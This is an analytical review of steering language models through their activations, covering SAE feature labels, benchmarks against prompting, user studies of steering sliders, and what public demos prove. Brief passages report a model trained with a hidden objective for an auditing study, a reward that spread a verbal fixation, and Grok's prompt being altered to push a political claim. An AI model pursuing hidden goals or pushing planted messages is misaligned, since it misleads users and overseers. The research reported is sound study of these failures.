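Ratings in *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggest that a label based on a feature's strongest activations can mislead, even for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response to the paper, points out that the median text activating this feature was rated irrelevant to the bridge. The label is accurate for strong activations, the range in which the demo held the feature, but is much less informative at weaker levels.

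Steering pushes activations to levels, and in contexts, that may not occur in ordinary text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that testing a label with one feature at one strength covers a single cell of a larger grid. They varied the strength along one axis and, along the other, compared steering one feature, steering several together, and pushing the activations in random directions.

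One of their examples is a Gemma 2 2B feature that activates when the model says it is only an AI. They asked the model questions such as which topic fascinated it. Without steering, 97% of its replies contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature down to −200 reduced this to 61%, as the label would suggest, but it also made the model speak as "we" in every reply, up from 6%. The text was about as varied as before, and 89% of the replies passed a strict check for repetition. A user who saw fewer disclaimers might have concluded that the label was right, although nothing in the label suggested the switch to "we".

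A feature with a similar label in Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, behaved still less predictably. Here the researchers asked about the model's identity, for instance whether it was sentient:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Turning up the disclaimer feature removed the disclaimers, and at +500 the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead. The label matches the model's behaviour when the feature is at its normal level, but steering the feature up or down moves the model away from that behaviour.

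However, most of the text in this second voice was poor. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 passed the repetition check, compared with 89 without steering. A standard detector, which checks for very short replies and for words or characters repeated in a row, flagged none of the 96. Studies that rely on such detectors may therefore report damaged text as successful steering.

The researchers also tested the SAE that Goodfire released for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They amplified a feature for discussing AI's capabilities and made unrelated requests for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. Between 50% and 80% of the replies contained vocabulary about minds and intelligence, but 83% still passed the repetition check.

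Combining features is even less predictable. In the Qwen model, the researchers turned down three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. At the strength they used, turning down any one of them left a soup recipe intact. With all three turned down, some recipes kept their layout but listed invented codes instead of ingredients. This matters for tools like Neuronpedia's, where users can test sliders separately and then combine them.

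The damage from strong steering depends on the direction of the push as well as its size, which was the only cause given in the toy example at the start. On Llama, turning down three features together ruined 21% of replies to everyday tasks. Random pushes of the same size ruined none of 120 replies, and the text stayed nearly as varied as usual. But a similar-sized push along just one of the features also did considerable damage on Llama, so combining the features may not have been the cause.

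Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not estimate how many labels fail this way. They tested 50 Qwen features for a change of voice like those above and found no other clear case. But they attribute this to the model, whose text had usually begun to deteriorate by the time its style changed.

### Agreements and conflicts

Whenever researchers scored free-form replies against a prompting baseline, prompting did at least as well overall as steering alone, and usually much better. The results on AxBench's scale, which runs from 0 to 2, show how large the difference can be:

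| Test | Model and layer | SAE features | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Arad and colleagues, filtered features | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Louapre, before clamping | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 15 | 0.44 | 1.67 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Louapre used a different judge and a single concept.

Anthropic's finding that prompts and features had comparable effects seems to conflict with this, but it concerned multiple-choice answers, which both methods could change substantially. Steering falls behind prompting mostly when the model must also write fluently and answer the question, which Anthropic's comparison did not measure.

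The success of Golden Gate Claude is compatible with the low AxBench scores. Anthropic needed only one good feature and could choose its strength by hand, while AxBench averaged over hundreds of features and used the same strength for all of them. Users of the demo also didn't mind a useless recipe if it was funny. Model size may have helped as well, since Claude 3 Sonnet apparently tolerated much stronger steering than Louapre's Llama, though nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

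The studies also measured different aspects of steering strength. Anthropic found one safe range for all 29 features, beyond which steering starts to damage the model. The others looked for the strength at which steering starts to work. Ronge and colleagues found that one coffee feature worked at 2 while some other features had no effect below 10, and Jørgensen and Hansen set the strength separately for each feature. These results are compatible, since features could share a damage threshold and still start to work at different strengths. A feature that starts to work only above that threshold would be useless as a control, however accurate its label.

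Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with Llama Scope, the SAE collection from which Ronge and colleagues got their coffee feature. Jørgensen and Hansen required good answers to requests, while Ronge and colleagues looked for a visible change in short continuations. The SAEs may also have been a poor match for the Instruct model, because Llama Scope's developers trained them on the base version, before Meta taught it to follow instructions. Louapre had more success steering the Instruct model with SAEs made for it.

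## Studies of recruited participants using steering controls

Benchmarks test steering on concepts that researchers have already named, against prompts that name the same concepts. People using a chatbot are often less sure what to ask for. They may feel that an email sounds cold without knowing how to fix it, or ask for a restaurant without mentioning that they are short of money. Much of the case for public steering controls rests on this difficulty, which fixed requests cannot test. Since 2024, several research groups have given small numbers of recruited participants steering controls or something similar and compared the results with an ordinary chatbot.

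### Matching replies to a preference

Steerable Chatbots is a research prototype from a team that includes several Google employees. It steers Gemma 2 9B with vectors for pairs of opposites, such as budget and luxury. If someone asks where to eat dinner, the model should suggest a cheap chain restaurant when steered towards budget and a Michelin-starred restaurant when steered towards luxury. The team chose the pairs and computed the vectors in advance, so users did not have to search through feature labels the way Neuronpedia users do.

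Fourteen participants tried three steerable interfaces and a baseline they could influence only through their messages. In SELECT, they set the steering strength themselves. In CALIBRATE, they compared example replies, and the software worked out the strength from their choices. LEARN estimated their preferences as the conversation went on.

The team then measured how closely the output followed people's stated preferences. The correlation was 0.46 for SELECT, 0.59 for CALIBRATE and 0.26 for LEARN, against 0.11 for the baseline. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures share, which was about 35% for CALIBRATE and 1% for the baseline.

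The interface with the highest correlation did not ask people to choose a steering strength. This makes sense because Louapre found that the right strength can vary from one question to the next. Most people can say which of two restaurant suggestions they prefer, even if they can't know in advance what a strength of 40% will do. But with so few participants, the difference between correlations of 0.46 and 0.59 could be chance.

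The low baseline figure shows that people's messages conveyed little of what they wanted. The messages could have conveyed more, since anyone who wants a cheap dinner can write "cheap". Steering helped with preferences that people had left out or expressed weakly.

The replies moved measurably closer to participants' preferences, but participants did not report significantly more satisfaction or control with the steerable versions. The study could easily have missed a moderate improvement, because with 14 people each trying every version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger.

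### Less effort, but not clearly more control

In *Steerable Chatbots*, the researchers decided what users could adjust. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that finds new sliders for each request. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, first writes 30 different drafts. The software reduces each draft to a single point by averaging the activations at layer 21 over all its tokens. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction in which the 30 points are most spread out, and two further directions at right angles to it.

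These directions start without names, so a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compares drafts from the two ends of each direction, generates a label of one or two words and identifies which end has more of that quality. The software drops a slider if its label is too similar to another, so users see one to three sliders. For an urgent message asking colleagues to help fix a crash, the sliders were Urgency, Formality and Directness. For a description of a thunderstorm, they were Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance.

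Auto Steer needed a description of the desired behaviour, but DimSteer proposes changes before the user has described any. It can only find qualities that vary among the drafts, so if all 30 are equally pompous, it is unlikely to offer a slider for pomposity. Users can name a missing quality, and the software then computes a steering vector from contrasting examples. In an earlier test by the same researchers, eight people made 245 requests for changes of style. About 73% of the discovered directions matched a requested change, but they covered only about 44% of what people had asked for.

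When the user moves the sliders, the software changes the activation h at each new token to

h′ = h + ‖h‖(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, each v is a slider's direction scaled to length 1, and each α is a slider's setting, from −1.5 to 1.5. If the activation has a length of 20, one slider at 0.5 adds a push of length 10, and at 1.5 it adds 30. Louapre's best strength was about half the usual activation length, so DimSteer's sliders go up to three times as far. The models and directions differ, and a pilot test had found that steering at layers 18 to 24 kept the text fluent. But the ends of these sliders may well damage a draft, and Mallavarapu and Gu did not have independent raters check the quality of the writing.

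In a study of DimSteer, 16 people revised five short texts with the sliders and the same five with typed instructions. Half began with the sliders. Both versions used the same model and could highlight what had changed. DimSteer normally accepts typed instructions too, but when testing the sliders, the researchers told participants to rely on them so that their effect could be measured alone.

| Measure | Typed instructions | Sliders |
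|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, 1–7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, 1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per text | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Revisions per text (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding and finished faster with them, even though each new slider setting took about 15 seconds to produce a draft. Participants probably still spent about a minute per text waiting, but they seem to have saved time on deciding what to write and typing it. Some of the saving may also have come from having only three sliders, which left participants with fewer things to try than if they could ask for anything.

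Fourteen of the 16 participants said the sliders took less effort, but only 11 preferred them overall. If people in general had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one study in five (p = .21). Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typed instructions. They split eight to eight on which they would rather use for their own writing. One participant who favoured typing valued "the freedom to explain what exactly I want", and several wanted to use both methods together, which the study's instructions had ruled out.

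Participants generally agreed that the labels described what the sliders did, with a median rating of 5. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described, with a median of 4.5, which was not significantly above the neutral point of 4 (p = .074). A label can describe the main change correctly and leave out others, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found. Participants could report only the side effects they noticed. A description of a storm contains few facts to get wrong, so errors like those in Goodfire's pirate experiment would probably not have come up.

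While using the sliders, 13 participants opened the view that highlights changes. Mallavarapu and Gu take this as a sign that people were checking the labels instead of trusting them, but 11 also opened it when they were typing instructions and had no labels to check.

### Changes people had not thought of

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them in a prompt. One participant had wanted the storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable but couldn't think how to describe it, and found that the Dissonance slider fit. If this result holds up, it is a better argument for such controls than the saving in effort, because people can't prompt for changes they haven't thought of.

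The figure of 15 out of 16 probably overstates the effect. The request about the crash already asked for an urgent message, so few people would have needed a slider to think of urgency. Some participants had already thought of the change and only lacked the label. One wanted "more seriousness" and recognised this as Formality, and another wanted a message "more straight to the point" and chose Directness. A chatbot would have understood either phrase. Participants also gave a single answer about all the sliders they had seen, after using them.

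A smaller test gives a more moderate estimate. Eight other people judged the labels for the four texts that all participants had revised, one label at a time and without using the sliders. They considered DimSteer's labels useful in 78 of 96 judgements, and in 28 of those 78 they had not anticipated the idea.

The same people judged labels that an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.6 Luna, suggested for the same texts. They found these useful in 81 of 96 judgements, but unanticipated in only 16. When people compared whole sets of labels, they chose DimSteer's 21 times out of 32. Looking at the variation in a model's activations may therefore produce less obvious suggestions than asking a chatbot, though the chatbot's were useful about as often.

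Neither test shows that people need steering to act on a suggestion, because someone who has seen the word "dissonance" can type it. A fairer baseline would have shown DimSteer's labels next to an ordinary chat box, to separate the benefit of the idea from that of the slider. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that their study does not separate the benefit of discovering the controls from the benefit of having sliders at all.

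### Sliders that leave the activations alone

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison because its technique, Malleable Prompting, gives users sliders without editing activations. For example, a user can type a request for a funny blog post and turn the word "funny" into a slider. The software doesn't need a feature, a label or a steering vector.

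Instead, it runs the model with and without the word and compares how likely each possible next token is. For a token x, the difference is

F(x) = log p(x with "funny") − log p(x without "funny")

and the slider multiplies this difference by λ, which runs from 0 to 3:

log p_λ(x) = log p(x without "funny") + λF(x)

The slider weakens or exaggerates the effect of a word that the user has already typed. Suppose the word "glitter" has a probability of 1% without "funny" in the prompt and 2% with it. The probability is 1% at λ = 0 and 2% at λ = 1, the same as with an ordinary prompt. It rises to 4% at λ = 2 and 8% at λ = 3, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

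Twelve people used Malleable Prompting and an ordinary chat, both running on Qwen3-8B, to reproduce emails and explanations that the researchers had written. Each text had three versions, which differed in features such as tone, audience and format. On average, participants met 3.61 of the four target preferences per version with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with ordinary chat, a small but statistically significant difference (p = .036). Their sense of control differed much more, averaging 6.25 out of 7 with Malleable Prompting and 4.08 with ordinary chat (p = .002).

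Participants rated DimSteer 6.00 for helping them discover new preferences, compared with 3.08 for ordinary chat. DimSteer could add suggestions from another language model, GPT-5.3, to a short prompt. Its two main attractions, easy adjustment and unexpected ideas, are therefore possible without steering.

Factors other than the slider also contributed to these ratings. Malleable Prompting highlighted the words that each control had influenced and kept a map of earlier versions, which the ordinary chat did not. The task also suited the system, since the researchers defined the target texts by the same kinds of preferences that its controls adjust. Still, sliders were popular, accounting for about half of the 530 controls that participants created and 86% of the adjustments they made. One participant said that when they asked ordinary chat for a text half as long, it cut the text to a fifth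 of its length, and all they could do was add more adverbs.

In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) built an even simpler slider that needs only prompts. GPT-5 mini wrote five versions of each answer to a scientific question, for readers from college students to senior researchers, and moving the slider switched between them. Thirteen of 16 participants appreciated the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct.

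Their complaint points to a weakness of prompts, which give imprecise control over the strength of a quality. When Panigrahi and August tested several models on 98 questions, the best one increased jargon at every step for only 46% of them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with instructions such as "formality: 2/7". Ideally, raising the number by one would raise the quality's strength by one point, as judged by another language model. The strength rose by only 0.32 points on average with typed numbers, and by 0.61 with the Malleable Prompting slider.

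If steering activations has a distinct benefit here, it may be a smoother slider, but the evidence so far is mixed. Goodfire reported gradual changes in the length of replies, while Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature and the tennis feature that Ronge and colleagues tried responded less smoothly. Mallavarapu and Gu did not measure how smoothly their sliders worked.

A direct test of steering would have participants use identical sliders that rewrite the prompt, scale the token probabilities, or steer the activations, without knowing which mechanism they were using. None of these studies ran such a test, so DimSteer's reduction in effort is evidence that sliders reduce effort, and only possibly that steering does.

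### Personas and hidden assumptions

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, a 2025 design study, asked what people without technical training would want from feature steering. The researchers built an interface on Goodfire's Ember, using Llama 3.1 8B, and revised it after testing it with users. They concluded that existing tools overwhelm people with choices about what to ask and which features to steer. The most valuable use they found was creating personas for particular purposes, which suggests that style sliders may not be the best use of access to a model's internals. They designed the interface around personas, with simpler controls and clear comparisons between replies.

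Steering suits personas in one respect, because a persona should last for a whole conversation and a steering vector applies the same push to every reply. People already create many personas by writing prompts, but they find it hard to predict the result. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predict its traits. For 11 of 15 traits, the predictions differed significantly from the levels the researchers calculated from the model's activations. Those calculations are an imperfect standard, since the one for hallucination followed the requested level only weakly.

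Some participants saw the calculated traits in a colourful chart before talking to their chatbot. They trusted the model more than the others did but did not revise their prompts more often. Displaying a model's internals can therefore reassure people without changing what they do. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that a different display had a more useful effect, making people better at judging how a model's behaviour drifts.

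*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a system built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. TalkTuner uses the model's activations to show users an estimate of what the model has inferred about their age, gender, education and social class. Users can correct a guess by locking the attribute to a value they choose, and the software then steers ten of the model's layers to match.

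Nineteen participants used the TalkTuner dashboard to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They were significantly more willing to use it than a plain chatbot, and five volunteered that they preferred its buttons to writing prompts. Nearly half found biased replies. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set his social class to low, and got an eight-day one.

Unlike a style slider, access to the activations shows users what the model has inferred about them, so they can correct errors they would otherwise not know about. Most of that benefit comes from the display rather than the steering controls, because a man who sees that the model has classified him as a woman can tell it that he is a man.

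Results from trying out other identities are harder to interpret. Fixing the model's guess about a user at 100% is a strong intervention, so the reply may differ from what a real person with that background would get. In a test by Chen and colleagues, the model first suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but after they set the user's class to low, it replied that none existed. This could reflect a stereotype about what poorer people can afford, or steering could have damaged the model's recall of facts. Researchers could test this by comparing the steered replies with replies to people who mention their circumstances in their own words.

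### Who took part, and under what conditions

The comparisons with ordinary chat were all small, and the results for people's sense of control vary:

| System | Participants | Model | What the control changes | Sense of control, compared with ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | 19 | Llama 2 13B | Activations | Higher |
| Steerable Chatbots | 14 | Gemma 2 9B | Activations | No significant gain |
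| DimSteer | 16 | Qwen3.5-4B | Activations | 9 of 16 felt more in control with sliders |
| Malleable Prompting | 12 | Qwen3-8B | Token probabilities | Higher |

A larger study was also inconclusive. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave non-experts a browser tool for moving activations between prompts and compared it with an existing teaching tool. With 61 participants, they could not tell whether either group had learned more.

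The participants were also unusual. Sixteen of the 19 people who tried TalkTuner were students or researchers. Thirteen of the 16 in the DimSteer study used AI for writing every day, as did everyone who tried Malleable Prompting. People with less practice at writing prompts might gain more from sliders or find them more confusing.

Typed instructions would probably have worked better with a leading chatbot than with the small models these studies used. DimSteer's participants needed three or four instructions to revise a short text with a 4-billion-parameter model. A stronger model might have needed only one, in which case the sliders would have saved less effort. But steering might also have degraded a stronger model's output less, so the sliders' advantage could have been smaller or larger.

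The tasks also suited sliders. Participants wrote short messages and descriptions or looked for recommendations, where tone and taste matter a great deal and there is often no single correct answer. Nobody had to produce working code or a long report. Eight of the 12 people who tried Malleable Prompting preferred plain prompts for simple, well-defined tasks, while 11 preferred the new controls when style was the main concern. The sliders still took some getting used to, and one participant had to try the maximum first to learn what the settings in between meant.

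DimSteer barred participants from typing instructions, which probably reduced their sense of control, since they could not ask for anything the sliders left out. The ban may also have made the tool look more efficient, because nobody spent time switching between sliders and typing. The divided preferences are therefore weak evidence of how people would like the full version, which allows both.

### Which hopes the results support

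Of the ideas people had after trying Golden Gate Claude, the wish for a slider has the best support. Participants found sliders easier than repeated instructions for adjusting style, and Mowshowitz's proposed settings for brevity and humour also adjust style. His proposed setting for sycophancy is different, because a user who enjoys flattery may not notice that a slider has failed to remove it. None of the interfaces let users test whether it had.

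These studies offer less support for software that adjusts the model in the background. LEARN, the interface closest to this, gave replies that matched people's preferences less well than replies from the two interfaces that asked for their input. The design study on Ember suggests that people would like to use steering for characters, as Mowshowitz imagined for games, but it does not suggest that steering creates better characters than a prompt does.

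These studies mostly asked people how the controls felt and whether the text matched what they wanted. To evaluate Goedecke's idea of a checkbox for better code or Mannhart's idea of an enthusiastic tutor, researchers would have to run the code or test the learners.

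## What public demos can and cannot show about control

People who say that steering gives them control over a model may mean several different things. A public demo can be good evidence for some of these claims and worthless for others:

| Claim | What an ordinary public demo can contribute |
|---|---|
| Steering changes the output | Strong support |
| It changes the output in the intended way | Support in particular cases, if someone stated the intention first |
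| It does so reliably and without side effects | Counterexamples only |
| It works better than prompting | Nothing, unless visitors can also try a prompted version |
| People can use it to reach their own goals | Anecdotes, unless the demo records the goals |
| It works for safety-relevant behaviour | Mostly counterexamples |

Golden Gate Claude settled the first claim for one feature in a large model. Visitors had no unsteered reply to compare with, but ordinary Claude does not put baked bricks in a pretzel recipe, as the steered version did. One clear case is enough to establish this claim, even though Anthropic picked the feature and users shared the funniest replies.

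To support the second claim, someone has to say beforehand what the change should be. A user who moves a slider and then reads the reply can interpret almost any change as fitting the label. With liamobuilds's cooking feature turned up, the model chose South Africa for its food, but choosing Italy for its food would have matched the label just as well.

Measuring reliability requires counting failures as well as successes while keeping the setting fixed. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of computing a steering vector on several older open models. They chose one strength for each method on practice data and kept it fixed for every later test, since a company is unlikely to readjust its steering for every new kind of prompt. They checked whether steering moved multiple-choice answers towards the target, whether the model kept its general abilities, and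 whether the effect survived changes such as an added role or a translation.

Many combinations failed at least one check. On hallucination questions, one method raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 58% to 84%, while another lowered it to 28%. The first method also raised the control score on ordinary prompts from 0.59 to 0.78, but the score fell to 0.67 when the researchers added a role to the prompt. A visitor who tried only ordinary prompts would have overestimated the method. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) recounts earlier work that called some concepts "anti-steerable" because adding the vector produced the opposite of the intended effect.

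Neuronpedia's side-by-side replies don't help with the fourth claim, because the unsteered model was never told to make the same change. Transcripts are also little help with the fifth claim, because they rarely record what the user hoped for, and many visitors only want to see what happens.

Control is hardest to demonstrate publicly for safety-relevant behaviour. Visitors could not test the harmful features that Goodfire had removed, and the failures that matter most may be rare. A model that gives a harmful reply in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of giving none in 300. A failure is more informative than a success, because a visitor who breaks the capped model in the Assistant Axis demo has shown that the protection is incomplete, even if many others could not break it.

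### How a demo can flatter the tool

Anthropic chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature from millions, and a famous landmark is easy to spot in a reply. It also set the steering strength high enough to make the effect obvious. A weaker setting might have left the recipes usable, but many visitors would have wondered whether anything had changed. These choices were sensible for a demonstration, but the result provides little evidence about how an average feature would behave or what strength a developer would want.

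The visitors also select themselves. Someone who seeks out a steering demo is probably more curious about AI than most people and more willing to try again after a bad reply. The hackathon participants who used Goodfire's API had a reason to find something that worked.

Novelty adds to a demo's appeal. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes research in which people's ratings of how attractive and pleasant a system was depended largely on how new it seemed. In *Steering While It Speaks* (2026), one user kept notes for four weeks on controls for changing a spoken briefing. These controls may not have involved activations. In the first week, curiosity about the controls took up some of the user's attention. By the third week, the user was steering mainly when looking at the screen.

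The same notes show why a count of slider movements is hard to interpret. Sometimes the user left the controls alone because the briefing was fine, and sometimes because they were walking or exercising and could not easily reach them. A log would record the same inactivity in both cases.

### A gallery of successes from a tool that usually fails

Selective sharing can hide a high failure rate even when every post is honest. For example, if a hypothetical tool does what its user wants in 15% of attempts and a thousand people try it ten times each, they get 1,500 successes and 8,500 failures. If they post one in ten successes but only one in 250 failures, the tool's public gallery contains 150 successes and 34 failures, so 82% of the posts show it working.

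The general rule is

odds of success in the gallery = true odds of success × (share of successes posted ÷ share of failures posted)

If the true odds of success are 15 to 85 and users are 25 times as likely to post a success as a failure, successes will outnumber failures in the gallery by about 4.4 to 1. Nobody can infer the true success rate from the gallery without knowing how often users post each kind of result, and operators rarely know that.

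A gallery can also make the better of two tools look worse. Suppose another tool succeeds in half of all attempts, but its users are only twice as likely to post a success as a failure. Successes would then make up 67% of its gallery, a smaller share than in the first tool's gallery, even though this tool succeeds more often.

Asking every visitor whether the tool worked would not fix this. If the tool succeeds on 15% of attempts and each of the thousand visitors makes ten independent attempts, about 800 will see at least one success and could truthfully say that it worked. If typing the same request would have succeeded 60% of the time, neither the gallery nor the survey would show that.

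The transcripts users chose to share can also exaggerate how often a steered model failed. Golden Gate Claude's mistakes were often the most entertaining part, so its surviving transcripts may make it look less capable than it was.

### Casper's objection and the replies

Stephen Casper criticised the evidence for Anthropic's method two days before the bridge demo opened. On 5 May 2024 he had published ten predictions about the company's next SAE paper, and he scored them when *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out. A Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces the list. Casper gave three predictions probabilities of 80% to 99%: that people would inspect the features and find them coherent, that the researchers would turn hand-picked features up or down, and that they would show a cherry-picked example of a useful kind of task.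 He gave the other seven 5% to 25%. Most of those required SAEs to compete with another method, for instance by removing a harmful behaviour better than screening the training data would.

By Casper's count, the paper did the first three and none of the other seven. In Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), a prediction with probability p earned 1 − p points if it came true and −p if it did not. The total therefore equals the number that came true minus the sum of the probabilities:

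3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, but the score is weak evidence for this. If the seven harder predictions were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none would come true.

Casper's main argument doesn't depend on the score. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but thought Anthropic had shown edits where success was easiest to find. He wanted researchers to choose a set of edits first, perhaps from an earlier paper on model editing, then test whether SAEs could make them and compare SAEs with other methods. He acknowledged that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs a lot of computing power before anyone can make the first edit, but he still thought one was needed.

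A commenter on the post said Anthropic could have run a simpler test by measuring whether clamping sycophancy features changed the model's scores on sycophancy benchmarks. Anthropic had already shown that turning up such a feature produced flattery.

Casper also suspected Anthropic of "safety washing", or presenting its research as safety work partly for publicity. He pointed to a policy memo that treated interpretability as a solved problem. Commenters replied that Anthropic's researchers had said plainly that much remained to be done, and blamed the venture capital firm that wrote the memo. Casper granted much of this but thought claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed to the misunderstanding.

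Mowshowitz replied that Casper was asking whether the technique beat the alternatives in practice, while Anthropic was asking whether it worked in a large model and what it could do. He thought Casper's criticism was a useful corrective to the excitement but set an unreasonable standard for one paper. He also argued that once researchers have trained an SAE, they can use it for many purposes and may discover things they were not looking for, an advantage that comparing methods on a single edit would not show.

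He expected most of the missing achievements within a year. The Manifold market had a similar deadline. It was on whether at least eight of the ten would happen by 26 May 2025 in a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" after its creator invited anyone who disagreed to make a case. Reaching eight would have required at least five of the seven harder items, so the result doesn't rule out progress on a few of them.

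Another commenter defended the paper by arguing that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests themselves but could not afford to train SAEs on such a large model. This commenter also thought eye-catching results were important for building interest in the field. Someone else was unsure that more interest would help. Interpretability researchers hope to detect subtle and dangerous failures in AI models, and this person thought it would be bad if people systematically overrated a field with that aim.

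The paper and the demo were good evidence that steering changes a large model's output, which Anthropic could show without beating prompting. But Casper was right that neither showed an advantage over other methods. Later benchmarks, in which prompting usually did better, supported his demand for a comparison.

Anthropic has since run a test closer to the kind he wanted, though it concerned finding a problem rather than steering. In *Auditing hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. Because the objective was set before the teams began, they could fail to find it.

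### Grok and the wrong diagnosis

A memorable demo can also mislead people about other systems. For several hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when X users asked about HBO's name changes or a baseball player's salary.

Kellogg attributed Grok's obsession to feature boosting of the kind Anthropic had used, and was pleased to see a real example. Hours later he wrote that there was "no other reasonable explanation". He found the behaviour almost identical to Golden Gate Claude's and estimated that xAI could have set it up in a day or two. He also said he had never worked out how to use the technique to improve a model's performance on tasks.

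Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media about the same replies suspected the system prompt instead. In *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Matthew Guzdial argued that a more sophisticated method would have affected only relevant questions and taken longer to set up. His first reason doesn't exclude steering, since Golden Gate Claude also brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions. His second reason, the speed of the change, was better evidence. The other scientist, Mark Riedl, also considered a faulty round of fine-tuning and a deliberate change like the one Anthropic made to Claude.

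Landymore reports another theory in *Smoking Gun?*, from an observer named Fraser, who thought the cause was a hidden "Post Analysis" that a different model wrote about each post and passed to Grok. Fraser relied partly on Grok's own references to this analysis, which are weak evidence because chatbots often invent explanations, as Golden Gate Claude did when it told Rice that it was being whimsical.

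xAI gave its explanation late the next day. According to the statement in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the change had bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

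xAI had an interest in blaming an unauthorised change, and it gave few details. Still, its account fits how quickly the behaviour started and stopped. It may even be compatible with Fraser's theory, depending on what the company meant by "prompt". Nothing in the statement points to feature steering.

Kellogg was wrong to infer steering just because the fixation resembled Golden Gate Claude's. That demo had shown that steering can cause a fixation, but so can an instruction in the prompt, and operators change prompts far more often than they steer features.

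Training can also cause a fixation, as OpenAI found when its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that user complaints about the model's manner led to an investigation of its verbal habits. Once GPT-5.1 was out, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies than before. In later usage data, an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, making mentions nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in the rest.

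The Nerdy system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared replies to the same training tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the personality gave higher scores to replies with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions also rose during training when the Nerdy prompt was absent, which suggested the habit had spread. Users had noticed something odd, but finding the cause required usage totals, comparisons and access to the training process.

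### What demos do well

User complaints were useful to OpenAI even though the users could not explain what they saw. Public demos can reveal failures in the same way. If a steered model fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, a team that runs 500 tests has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure. A demo with 100,000 conversations would produce about ten, and a single reproducible report could start an investigation. Selective sharing does little harm here, because a real failure still counts even if nobody posts the successes.

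Demos can also lead to research questions. Rice's game raised the question of how well an instruction can counteract steering, and the bridge demo prompted Louapre's measurements. Several research groups later tested the kind of slider Jskf wanted.

Golden Gate Claude made it easy for the public to understand that a company can change what a chatbot talks about without retraining it. During the Grok episode, Platformer used the demo to explain to general readers that amplifying a concept inside a model takes much more work than editing its prompt. Although the demo misled Kellogg, it helped these readers tell the two methods apart.

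### An informative demo

An operator could turn a demo into a useful experiment with little effort. The operator would first get visitors' permission to log their sessions and tell them that some versions of the controls might do nothing. Before seeing any controls, visitors would enter a request and say what they wanted to change, for example "less formal, but keep all the dates". This would prevent them from choosing a goal to fit the result.

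The software would then randomly assign each visitor to steering, prompting or a sham. All three groups would see the same slider, with the same label and waiting time. Moving the slider would change the activations for the steering group and a hidden instruction for the prompting group, say from "slightly less formal" to "much less formal". For the sham group, it would have no effect, and the model would write another unsteered reply. The operator would have to decide in advance how the software chooses a feature for each goal. If the software found no suitable feature, that would count as a failure of steering, since a real user would face the same problem.

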